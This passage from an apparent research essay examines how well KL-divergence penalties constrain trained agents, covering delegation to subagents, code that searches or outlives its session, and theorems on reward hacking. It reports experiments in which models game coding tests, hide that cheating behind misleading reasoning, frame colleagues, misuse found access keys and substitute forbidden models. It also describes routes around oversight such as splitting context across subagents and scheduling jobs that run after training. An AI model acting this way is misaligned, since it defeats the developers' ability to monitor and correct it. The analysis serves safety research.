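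An orchestrator can also learn to delegate more without such a bonus. After Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned their orchestrator on Gemini's decisions, it made 56 per cent more attempts in total. The extra attempts probably contributed to its better results, and the average cost of a task rose from $0.36 to $0.68.

When subagents are copies of the trained policy, a dangerous change can add too little to the divergence to be noticed. If training raises each copy's chance of causing a disaster from one in a million to one in 10,000, the divergence rises by 0.00036 nats per copy. For 100 copies, that is 0.036 nats in a total of 4,000 that mostly reflects wording. Yet about 1 per cent of tasks would now include a disaster, assuming the copies' mistakes are independent. With 300 copies, about 3 per cent would.

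The copies' mistakes may not be independent, because the copies share weights and often have similar prompts. A web page that misleads one copy may well mislead most of the others that read it. Correlated mistakes like these affect fewer tasks but do more harm to each affected task.

### Why can an unchanged subagent act unusually?

A subagent's behaviour depends on its prompt, and the orchestrator writes much of that prompt. In Ruan and colleagues' system, the orchestrator chooses each subagent's instruction, context, tools and model. Feng and colleagues also let the orchestrator set a limit on the subagent's steps and revise the goal, context, tools and limit while the subagent is working.

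On 50 GAIA tasks, Ruan and colleagues kept the subagents' model, tools and system prompt the same and changed only the context that the orchestrator passed on. The system solved 86 per cent of the tasks when subagents received just an instruction, 84 per cent when they received the orchestrator's whole history, and 96 per cent when the orchestrator selected what was relevant. The best result is only five or six tasks ahead of the others, so the exact figures are uncertain. But it fits the general point that the same weights can produce noticeably different behaviour depending on the context another model supplies.

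A divergence measured on the subagent's tokens doesn't reflect such differences because it compares two models in the same context. Suppose a subagent runs on the reference model and, with ordinary prompts, deletes a user's data once in a million subtasks. With the prompt "Free up as much disk space as you can, then run the build", it does so 90 per cent of the time. The subagent's divergence is zero in both cases because the reference model would behave the same way given the same prompt.

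The penalty counts the change on the orchestrator's tokens. Suppose the reference orchestrator writes the disk-space prompt in 1 per cent of tasks and the trained orchestrator always writes it. The divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The reference system deletes data in 0.9 per cent of tasks and the trained system in 90 per cent. The divergence between the two systems in whether the data survives is 3.9 nats, which is less than the 4.6 nats the penalty counted.

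The accounting is therefore correct, but a developer who has tested the reference only as a single agent will misread it. In those tests, the reference deletes data once in a million tasks, so a policy that always did so directly would diverge by 13.8 nats, and a total of 4.6 nats would seem too low to allow it. An orchestrator that delegates can get close to the same result with a divergence of only 4.6 nats, because it only has to write a prompt that the reference itself writes fairly often. The safety argument therefore depends on how often the system deletes data when the reference directs the same subagents. Few developers are likely to have measured this, because it requires running the untrained orchestrator on many long and expensive tasks.

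A weak penalty also does little to prevent unusual prompts. If a strange instruction makes the subagents more successful during reinforcement learning, the orchestrator will tend to repeat it. With Liu and colleagues' coefficient of 0.0001, a prompt that the reference model would write once in a million times lowers the reward by about 0.0014, which a small improvement in the success rate would outweigh.

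Delegation can also separate an action from the information that would make it look wrong. A single agent that has read a confidential agreement might refuse a request to email a customer list to an outside address. If an orchestrator gives the agreement to one subagent and the list to another, the second subagent sees only an ordinary request to send a file. Its response can be typical of the reference model, while the system as a whole does something the reference model would rarely do as a single agent.

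Giving subagents more of the context would help in this case. Liu and colleagues' executors receive the overall task and the results of earlier steps along with their own subtask, but they are told to use the overall task only as context and not to attempt anything beyond the subtask. An executor might notice a conflict but has no clear way to raise it except by reporting that it can't complete its work. In Feng and colleagues' system, a subagent can stop and send the orchestrator its evidence, which gives the orchestrator a chance to correct a bad instruction unless it has learned to prefer that instruction.

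Developers can also change the orchestrator's behaviour without training, by editing its prompt. Ruan and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read records of completed tasks and revise the orchestrator's instructions over five rounds. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 72 to 75 per cent, and the average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57. The weights stayed the same, so if the orchestrator and a reference with the same weights had both been given the revised prompt, the divergence penalty would have been zero. To detect the change, the developer would have to compare the orchestrator using the new prompt with the reference using the old one.

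## What does the penalty see of code that the model writes and runs?

The penalty applies to the text of the code, which consists of action tokens, but not to the code's execution, however long it takes. Anything the program prints returns to the context as masked environment tokens.

Leaving a program's output out of the penalty causes no error in the divergence, just as leaving out search results causes none, because a given program behaves the same way whichever model wrote it. But a few lines of code can search through an enormous number of possibilities, and the penalty doesn't measure how much searching the code does.

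### A script that tries a million candidates

Suppose a delivery company asks an agent for a cheap schedule for its vans. The company's software already has one function that makes a random schedule and another that estimates its cost, so the agent only has to write:

```python
plans = (random_plan() for _ in range(1_000_000))
print(min(plans, key=cost))
```

The script is about 40 tokens long, so at the earlier mean of 0.005 nats per token, it adds about 0.2 nats to the trajectory's divergence. The computer makes a million schedules and prints only the cheapest, so the other 999,999 never enter the agent's context.

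Nats can also measure how strongly the script selects among schedules. The comparison is then between the schedule it prints and a single random schedule. For the best of N independent draws, the standard formula is

KL(best of N ‖ one draw) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

With a million draws, this is 13.8 − 1.0 = 12.8 nats.

We can derive the formula by giving each schedule a rank u, the share of random schedules that cost more. A single random schedule is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The winner could be any of the N draws, and the other N − 1 must all be worse, so the winner's rank has density N · u^(N−1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives this density relative to a single draw, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) averages its logarithm to get the formula.

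The formula is exact when scores vary continuously, so that two draws never tie. Researchers, including Stiennon and colleagues in their work on summaries, often treated it as exact for language models too. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound for a model with a finite number of possible outputs. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ for N draws, so it is nearly exact when draws almost never repeat. For a million draws, this guarantee is useful only if δ is far below one in a trillion.

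The error can be large when there are few possible outputs. Beirami and colleagues give the example of two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps rising with the number of draws. If the delivery company had only 1,000 possible schedules, all equally likely, a million draws would almost certainly include the best one, and the true divergence would be ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The figure of 12.8 assumes there are vastly more possible schedules than draws.

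### Divergence and the amount of optimisation

The token penalty includes none of the 12.8 nats, but it hasn't necessarily missed any divergence. It measures distance from the reference model, whereas the 12.8 nats measure distance from one random schedule. If the reference would write the same script equally often, the system hasn't diverged from it, because both models would deliver equally cheap schedules.

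Suppose instead that the reference writes the script in half its attempts and otherwise submits one random schedule, while the trained policy always writes the script. The penalty then measures a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. By the data-processing inequality, the schedules that the two systems deliver can't diverge by more than that, even though the script performs 12.8 nats of selection each time it runs.

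Divergence from a reference and the amount of optimisation are therefore different quantities, and a penalty limits only the divergence. Changing the number in the script from 1,000,000 to 1,000 would reduce the selection to 5.9 nats, but the penalty for writing the larger number depends only on how likely the reference is to write it.

More optimisation makes a flaw in the program's scoring more likely to affect the result. Suppose one random schedule in a million sends the vans over a closed bridge, and a bug in the cost function scores that schedule better than any valid one. An agent that submits a single random schedule makes this mistake once in a million tasks. A script that tries a million random schedules and keeps the best-scoring one makes it in 63 per cent of runs, whether the agent or the reference runs it. A developer who tested the reference without letting it run code would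 think the mistake was extremely rare, and would wrongly expect a small divergence to keep it rare.

The number of draws doesn't fully measure optimisation either. A script that keeps adjusting its best schedule might check only 10,000 schedules and still find one in the best trillionth. Picking at random from the best trillionth diverges by 27.6 nats from a single random draw, more than twice the figure for a million independent draws. A model can call strong search methods from ordinary software libraries in one line, though this doesn't settle how long a program for a very capable optimiser would have to be.

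### How far the effects of code reach

The same accounting applies to programs with much wider effects:

| What the code does | What the penalty counts | What returns to the context | What no training term records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates something | The script | The result | The intermediate steps |
| Searches in a loop | The loop and any scoring rule the model writes | The best candidate | The rejected candidates and the amount of selection |
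| Calls a language model | The program and its prompt template | What the program prints, often shortened | The finished prompts and the answers, unless training also covers those calls |
| Trains another model | The training script and the command that starts it | Progress messages and test scores | How the other model's behaviour changed |
| Keeps running after the trajectory | The program and the command that starts it | Often just an identifier | Everything the process does afterwards |

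The omission is harmless for a simple calculation. Zhou and colleagues' mathematics system, for example, lets the model do arithmetic in Python. If the model did the same arithmetic in its written reasoning, the penalty would cover every step, so moving work from reasoning into code reduces the number of tokens covered, even when the answer is the same.

### Programs that call a language model

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system for inputs too long to fit in a model's context. The harness stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The main model writes code that divides the input into pieces and sends them to a language model, often inside a loop. After each step, the main model receives only the length and a short sample of what the code printed.

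Prime Intellect's *Recursive Language Models* (2026) presents another version, in which the code can send a batch of prompts in parallel. By default, the main model can read at most 8,192 characters of the output per turn. Only the models that the code calls can use tools other than Python, so the main model doesn't have to read the web pages they open.

The main model can have its program build subagents' prompts from a template, whereas the earlier orchestrators wrote each subagent's instructions themselves. If the program adds the same 20-token instruction to each of 10,000 passages, the penalty applies to those 20 tokens only once, and they are the only tokens in the finished prompts that the main model wrote. Such numbers are realistic, since Zhang and colleagues had to warn one model, Qwen3-Coder, against making too many calls because it otherwise made thousands for basic tasks.

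As with subagents, the answers cancel out of the divergence if they come from a fixed model, but not if they come from the weights in training. To train RLM-Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues recorded runs in which the much larger Qwen3-Coder wrote the code and Qwen3-8B answered the calls. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Qwen3-Coder's turns from about 1,000 of these runs. They left out the answers because they reasoned that the calls were ordinary requests and the hard part was learning to write the code. This training was supervised, and the paper mentions no divergence penalty. In a separate experiment, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for 150 steps, but the paper doesn't specify whether those updates covered the calls.

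In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a Python function starts a new copy of the policy, which can start further copies. Each copy earns a reward for its own success and, in some runs, a bonus based on how many of the copies it started succeeded. Training covers the tokens of every copy, but the objective as stated has no penalty for diverging from a reference. According to *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), most recursive systems use a frozen model, and most methods that do train delegation go only one level deep.

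Adding a penalty to this method would not necessarily limit the system-level divergence. Gandhi and colleagues give each level of the tree the same total weight so that many subagents don't dominate training. In the earlier swarm example, the orchestrator diverged by 4 nats and each of 100 subagents by 40, for a total of 4,004. A penalty that weighted the two levels equally would use their average, 22 nats, whether there were 100 subagents or 1,000.

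Code can also apply the best-of-N method to the model itself. If a program requests 64 answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score, its output can diverge from a single answer by up to 3.2 nats, although every answer came from the reference. Dividing up the work can achieve more than repeated sampling. In a crafting game, Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agent solved 96 per cent of tasks, while a model trained to work alone solved 87 per cent, even when one success in 25 attempts was enough. The two models were trained differently, so the program structure doesn't account for the whole gap.

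### Jobs that train another model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could train other models. Each agent received a small base model, a benchmark to improve on, and ten hours with one H100 graphics processor. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It wrote a script for supervised fine-tuning and started it with a one-line command. The job reached a time limit after nearly six hours, so the agent cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000 and tried again. The agent's context received progress messages, an error code and test scores, which eventually rose from 0 to 37 per cent.

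These were tests of finished agents, so no divergence penalty applied during them. If a developer trained an agent on such tasks with a penalty, the penalty would apply to the script and commands the agent wrote. It wouldn't measure how far Gemma had moved from its original behaviour, because the agent didn't write Gemma's tokens. Gemma's training would include an anchor to that original behaviour only if the agent put one in the script.

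Some agents avoided the intended work by training on the test questions, or by downloading a model that its developer had already fine-tuned and submitting it as their own. Others used access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. Downloading a model is a normal part of these tasks, so a reference model might give the download command a fairly high probability even when the rules forbid using that particular model. The penalty would then do little to prevent the substitution.

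The best agent in Rank and colleagues' tests averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the official fine-tuned models. Agents have improved since then. *Athanor* (2026) reports that a team of four agents raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 15.9 to 67.3 on a different set of six tasks, in 104 hours and for about $12,000. The official fine-tuned version scored 66.5. An agent's code can therefore produce a model as capable on those tasks as the developer's release, but a penalty on the agent would count only the text the agent wrote.

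### Processes that outlive the trajectory

An agent can also start a program that keeps running after the model has stopped writing. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a coding system in which the model receives only a tracking ID when it starts a background task, and a later message triggers the model to run again and read the results. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a background service that keeps an agent and its subagents running after the user disconnects.

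Stopping such a process can be difficult. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the command-line agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini and found that a task's identifier can refer to a wrapper around the process instead of the process itself. An agent may therefore receive a report that the task has stopped while the process is still running.

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that last weeks of simulated time, such as watching a prediction market and sending an alert before the price moves. In one version, the model writes a watcher program that runs between its turns and can use the agent's tools. In another, it schedules jobs that each start a short new session. On a price-checking task, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 100 per cent by writing a watcher that checked the prices and sent the notifications itself.

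A penalty would count the text of that watcher once, however many notifications it later sent. The data-processing inequality still covers those notifications because they are consequences of the text, but it doesn't cover new text from the trained model. Suppose a scheduled job starts the trained model once a day for 30 days, and each session writes 2,000 tokens with an average divergence of 0.002 nats per token. The sessions add 120 nats that the original trajectory doesn't include. To count them, the developer would have to link the sessions and either wait a month or simulate the passage of time.

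The reward can miss these effects too. If the training software scores a task and then deletes the virtual machine, a job scheduled for the next day never runs and can't lower the reward. Training may even reinforce the command that scheduled the job if the rest of the trajectory went well. In deployment, the machine stays on and the job runs. A divergence penalty could discourage the command during training, but only if the reference model rarely schedules such jobs.

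## Do anchored models behave more safely in experiments and in theory?

Anchored models behave more safely in some experiments, mainly when the penalty is strong enough to also limit how much reward the model gains. With the weak penalties common in recent training, models still learn to cheat on coding problems, and search agents become easier to misuse. In theory, even a small divergence can permit bad behaviour if the reward contains rare but enormous errors, or if the reference model gives too much probability to behaviour that nobody intended. Most experiments measure single replies, and there is much less evidence on agents.

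### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can optimise a flawed reward before the results get worse. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on the results. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

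If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed one of two curves:

best-of-N sampling: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The first curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL at which it peaks, and the second at about 7.4 times.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength in one set of reinforcement-learning runs, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A penalty raised the proxy score that the policy could reach at a given divergence, but it did not change the gold score at that divergence. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, which is still useful to a developer who knows roughly where the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training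 settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more divergence than best-of-N sampling for a similar improvement, so the number of nats at which further optimization becomes harmful depends on the method.

Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods' GPT-4-judged win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and accounted for how much preference data the proxy was trained on. Its law explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in its experiments.

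The finding about the penalty has held up less well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared several ways of restraining training on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Unrestrained training usually improved only modestly on the starting model, while a KL penalty worked "decently well". Resetting the reference model was sometimes better, and penalizing the size of the training gradient was usually best, especially when the reward model was weak. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal divergence, while the later paper compared each method's final model.

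### When a tiny divergence earns a huge reward

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. They ask how often the reference model produces answers with very large errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x². The reference then makes an error above a million once in a trillion answers. A policy that does so once in 100,000 answers gains at least 10 units of expected reward but diverges by only 0.00015 nats. A policy that makes errors above a billion once in 100 million answers gets the same gain with a divergence of about 0.0000002 nats. The true value of the answers hardly changes. If the chance of an error above x were e^(−x), which isn't heavy-tailed, the same gain would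 require a divergence of about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves arbitrarily high expected reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They also prove that if the reward's error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit. They acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of true value.

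Researchers tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence in 1 per cent of answers would have increased the divergence by 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy-tailed errors therefore seem more like a risk for future reward models than a problem with these two.

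Many agents receive a reward between 0 and 1, which can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Ordinary reward hacking is still possible, for example when an agent gets full reward by editing the tests.

### An agent that waits for something new

Cohen and colleagues locate a different weakness, in the reference itself. Their theory starts from a strict constraint on the agent's actions:

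KL(policy ‖ reference) = max over observations of Σ policy(actions) · ln [policy(actions) / reference(actions)]

The sum runs over every sequence of actions up to some time limit, and both policies condition each action on everything before it. Only actions count toward the divergence, as with a correct loss mask. Because the constraint uses the maximum, the bound on the divergence holds whatever the tools return. The constraint also covers the agent's whole remaining lifetime and is stricter than any training penalty described so far.

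The reference in the theorem is a Bayesian imitator. It gives every computer program that could predict behaviour a prior weight of 2^(−length in bits), so shorter programs get more weight. It then updates the weights on a record of what trusted people did, and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. No computer could run this procedure exactly.

The theorem says that when an event happens for the first time, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward from then on while staying close to the imitator. The proof has four steps:

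1. Take any program that predicts the trusted people. Write a second version that makes the same predictions until a certain event E happens, and then acts to get nearly the maximum reward.
2. The second version is longer by Δ bits. These describe E, the reward function, the target level of reward and a planning procedure.
3. If E has never happened, the two versions have made identical predictions, so no evidence favours either. The second keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the first one's weight.
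4. Once E happens, the reward-seeking versions together have at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. A policy that behaves like them from then on diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or 0.69 · Δ nats.

The agent incurs this divergence only once, however long it continues. If Δ is 100 bits, 69 nats is enough. The coding agent from earlier, with a total limit of 500 nats over 100,000 action tokens, could have a Δ of up to 721 bits, or about 90 bytes of program. Whether a useful strategy fits into 90 bytes depends on the programming language and on how simple the reward and the event are.

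An agent can also keep its whole divergence allowance unused by imitating the reference until E happens. E need not be very complicated, because Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Recording more trusted behaviour therefore raises the safe divergence limit extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

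Replacing KL with total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes) would make things worse. Under a total variation limit, the best policy raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. A finite KL limit at least rules out any action that has zero probability under the reference.

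### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on conversations between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference. The agent wrote the teacher's lines. A sentiment classifier rewarded the agent by scoring each student reply between 0 and 1, with higher scores for happier-sounding replies. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

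The researchers found that an ordinary fixed penalty either failed to restrain the agent once it found a high-reward strategy or was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They instead built a network that accepts a total KL budget for the conversation and shapes its next-token probabilities to stay within it. They trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The agents often learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and keeping exchanges short left room for more of them. The first few silences used most of the divergence budget. After that, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence.

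GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations and preferred the untrained Mixtral to the 10-nat agent in 84.7 per cent of pairs and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7 per cent. It preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent in 82.3 per cent, so the tighter budget helped.

A policy 10 nats from its reference could always do something the reference does about once in 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them.

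They then doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total budgets the same, which halved the average divergence per token. Silence remained about as common with a total budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. A low average per token therefore did not indicate more normal behaviour, and the researchers advise developers to consider total divergence.

The experiment had only six usable runs, all in one environment and all with a KL limit. The bad behaviour was condescending at worst. Silence was a simple strategy, but its simplicity didn't come from maximising the reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple. It supports the claim that a predictive model readily accepts simple patterns that the people it imitates would rarely produce.

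### Does the theorem apply to current agents?

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularised to a purely predictive base model. The published recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 show that this is no longer true. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, modern recipes use a small fixed KL coefficient (β) or, in many recipes for reasoning models, no KL term. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) sets the KL coefficients in both the reward and the loss to zero, even though its training is meant to improve safety. When a recipe does use a reference model, that model has often already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so it isn't a pure predictor of human text.

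The theorem shows that a KL limit may be too weak, and a model trained without one lacks even that limit.

The theorem also assumes that the reference is an ideal imitator, which gives some weight to every program, including "behave normally until E, then maximise reward". A neural network might give such a strategy far less probability than the ideal imitator does, or more. The Mixtral experiment measured the divergence penalty for staying silent, but nobody seems to have measured the penalty for switching to reward-seeking after a new event. Cohen and colleagues say their models were too weak to test this directly.

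Training may also fail to find a policy even though it exists. If E never happens during training, the agent gets no reward for its behaviour after E, so training can't reinforce that behaviour directly. A capable agent might still work out the strategy by generalising from other tasks, and the theorem is really about agents that can plan this well.

For the theorem to matter, near-maximal reward must also be harmful. This assumption fails in a mathematics exercise with a reliable checker, where the best policy just solves the problem. It is more plausible for an agent that can access the software that computes its reward, since tampering with that software might be the surest way to get a perfect score.

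### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference. It ranks the programs by weight after seeing the trusted behaviour, and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining program gives it. For instance, three programs might disagree about two actions:

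| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Program 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Program 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cautious reference | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The last row adds up to 0.7. With the other 0.3, the reference asks a person what to do.

If α is small enough, the program that correctly describes the trusted person will, with high probability, always be among those kept. The cautious reference then never assigns an action more probability than the person would. Any policy within b nats of this reference is therefore also within b nats of the person, a guarantee that an ordinary imitator doesn't provide. If the person would never take some action, the reference assigns it zero probability, so no policy within a finite number of nats of the reference can take it.

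Nobody knows how to compute this reference for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on this approximation where a catastrophe is possible. The agent would also have to stop and ask for help, although their theory implies that these requests become rare over time. An agent tied closely to human behaviour may also never use all of its abilities.

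### Experiments that vary the penalty

The UK AI Security Institute tested different strengths of divergence penalty in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). It trained four open models, Olmo 7B and 32B and GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, on coding problems with the penalty coefficient β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02. Three known flaws in the environment let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. The prompt described these flaws and told the model not to exploit them. All four models learned to cheat at most of these values of β. In a wider comparison on Olmo 32B, with β up to 0.1, the model learned to cheat faster and more consistently at lower penalties, so a stronger penalty gave some protection, at least for a while.

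Golechha and colleagues also tested whether the cheating spread into other bad behaviour, such as disrupting monitoring or framing a colleague. Olmo 7B behaved badly in 4.0 per cent of these tests on average when trained without a penalty and in 4.3 per cent when trained with a penalty of β = 0.02. It framed a colleague 18 per cent of the time with or without the penalty. In some of their other runs, misbehaviour seemed slightly more common without a penalty, but the effect was inconsistent.

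The penalty had a clearer side effect on the models' written reasoning. In a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom trained Olmo 32B three times with β = 0.02 and three times without a penalty. The penalised models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. Qwen2.5-32B's reasoning was often misleading without a penalty and nearly always misleading with one.

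The likely explanation is that the reference model rarely writes about cheating, so the trained model is penalised more for reasoning that mentions it. The reward depends only on whether the program passes. A model that can find the flaw without written reasoning therefore does best by writing ordinary reasoning and then cheating. The KL on reasoning tokens was much lower when the reasoning was misleading. This is a serious problem for developers who read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

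Applying the penalty only to the program roughly halved the rate of misleading reasoning. Successful cheating earned a reward of 4, and subtracting 0.5 for a mismatch made the reasoning honest again. However, the models that cheated openly showed more misalignment in other tests than those that hid it, so the penalised model was safer on that measure, even though its cheating was harder to detect. These runs involved three simple flaws that could be exploited on every problem, and an exploit that takes reasoning to find might leave more evidence.

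A stronger penalty can also greatly reduce accuracy. In one test from *Wrong the Same Way*, ordinary training had already brought reward hacking about 10 percentage points below the rate implied by the starting model's mix of answers. Raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 removed that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent.

### Refusals after training on mathematics and code

The best evidence that anchored models stay safe comes from single replies. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics or code, using 1,418 harmful or sensitive prompts from five datasets. After reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, the average harmfulness score fell by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points. After supervised training on worked solutions,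 the score rose by 0.83 and the share by 25 percentage points.

Individual models differed from the averages. On the largest dataset, the researchers' own 32-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 9.9 per cent of prompts before reinforcement learning and 15.7 per cent afterwards. The rate for a mathematics model fell from 62.6 to 38 per cent in one run. Improvements in models that were unsafe to begin with therefore helped to offset a decline in a safer one. The two models with supervised training still did worse than the safer model, rising from the same 9.9 per cent to 27.5 and 50.3 per cent.

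It isn't clear that the penalty caused this result. In their own runs, Cho and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.0001 for 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one, and didn't test other values. Shenfeld and colleagues had earlier found that models kept their general abilities after reinforcement learning with no KL term.

Cho and colleagues also derive how far safety can drift under the best penalised policy:

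change in safety = Cov(safety, exp(success/β)) / E[exp(success/β)]

Both the covariance and the average are taken over the reference's answers. If success and safety are uncorrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same for any β. If they are correlated and β is tiny, the best policy is about as safe as the reference's successful answers. For example, if 95 per cent of the reference's answers were safe but only 80 per cent of its successful ones were, training would move the policy's safety rate towards 80 per cent. Correct arithmetic has little to do with refusing harmful requests, which fits the experimental results. For an agent that earns its reward by using tools, success and safety may be closely related.

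### Search agents

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, tested how learning to use a search engine affects a model's refusals. They started with Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters that already followed instructions and refused harmful requests. They then used PPO or GRPO to train the models on ordinary factual questions, much as in Search-R1. Throughout training, they applied a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 and a mask over the search results.

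On plain harmful requests, the trained models' refusal scores were within a point of the originals'. The trained models often turned the request into a harmless search, such as one for the legal consequences of a crime. But the trained Llama model still sent harmful queries in 57 per cent of cases when it searched the web.

The difference became much larger when a short prompt made the model search before it could refuse. Search safety, as scored by another model, was up to 69 per cent lower for Qwen and up to 70 per cent lower for Llama than in the original models. The trained models tended to keep searching for further parts of the harmful request, while the originals more often reworded it safely. Safety fell as training progressed and question-answering improved. Yang and colleagues think the reward caused this, because a query that closely matches the user's question tends to find the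 answer. If so, success and safety are related, and the condition in Cho and colleagues' result no longer holds.

One plausible reason the penalty did not prevent this decline is that it was weak. The smallest step in the reward scheme was 0.1, equal to the penalty for a divergence of 100 nats. The training questions were also harmless, so the penalty never measured changes in the model's responses to harmful requests. The reference model, the original Qwen, was not reliably safe either. It scored only 36 out of 100 for search safety in a separate test on harmful requests.

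Yang and colleagues restored search safety to the original level with a different penalty. They found a direction in the original model's internal activations that separated harmful searches from harmless ones, and reduced the reward when a query pointed in the harmful direction. This took 200 training steps on harmless questions and barely affected accuracy. The repair runs also raised the KL coefficient to 0.01, which makes it harder to tell which change helped. In a comparison run with a random direction, the extra penalty was always zero and the model recovered no safety. If that run also used a coefficient of 0.01, then making the KL penalty ten times as strong restored no safety by itself.

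Each configuration had only one training run, but the decline appeared across both model families, all four sizes and both algorithms. Yang and colleagues did not test other tools, such as code execution, or vary the KL penalty on its own. No published study appears to have varied a divergence penalty in a multi-agent system and measured the effect on safety.

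## What would have to hold for anchoring to protect a deployed agent?

Anchoring would protect a deployed agent only if the agent stayed close, over whole tasks and in real working conditions, to a comparison system that rarely causes harm. A divergence penalty can't guarantee this because it acts only during training. Afterwards, a developer can change the tools, prompts or subagents without touching the anchored weights, and normally no software measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved.

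### What changes after training

In deployment, the software samples from the trained weights without computing log-ratios against the reference. If the agent writes a command that the reference would almost never write, the harness runs it like any other. The penalty affects the agent's behavior only through the weights it helped to produce. By contrast, a quantilizer's cap and the lifetime constraint in Cohen and colleagues' theory apply while the agent acts.

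Working conditions change too. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a deployed system can drift through its prompts, model, retrieval system, tools, user feedback or rules for refusing requests. For an agent, each common change breaks a different assumption:

| Change after training | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|
| The agent gets new tools | Measurements made with the old tools still apply |
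| Operators write different prompts | Training included the contexts that matter |
| Tasks become longer | The total divergence stays small |
| The agent keeps a memory between tasks | Each task is a separate trajectory |
| The harness summarises the context | The penalty covered the summaries and the actions behind them |
| A developer updates a subagent or switches vendor | The environment is the one the developer tested |
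| Users run several attempts and keep one | A single run produces the outcome |

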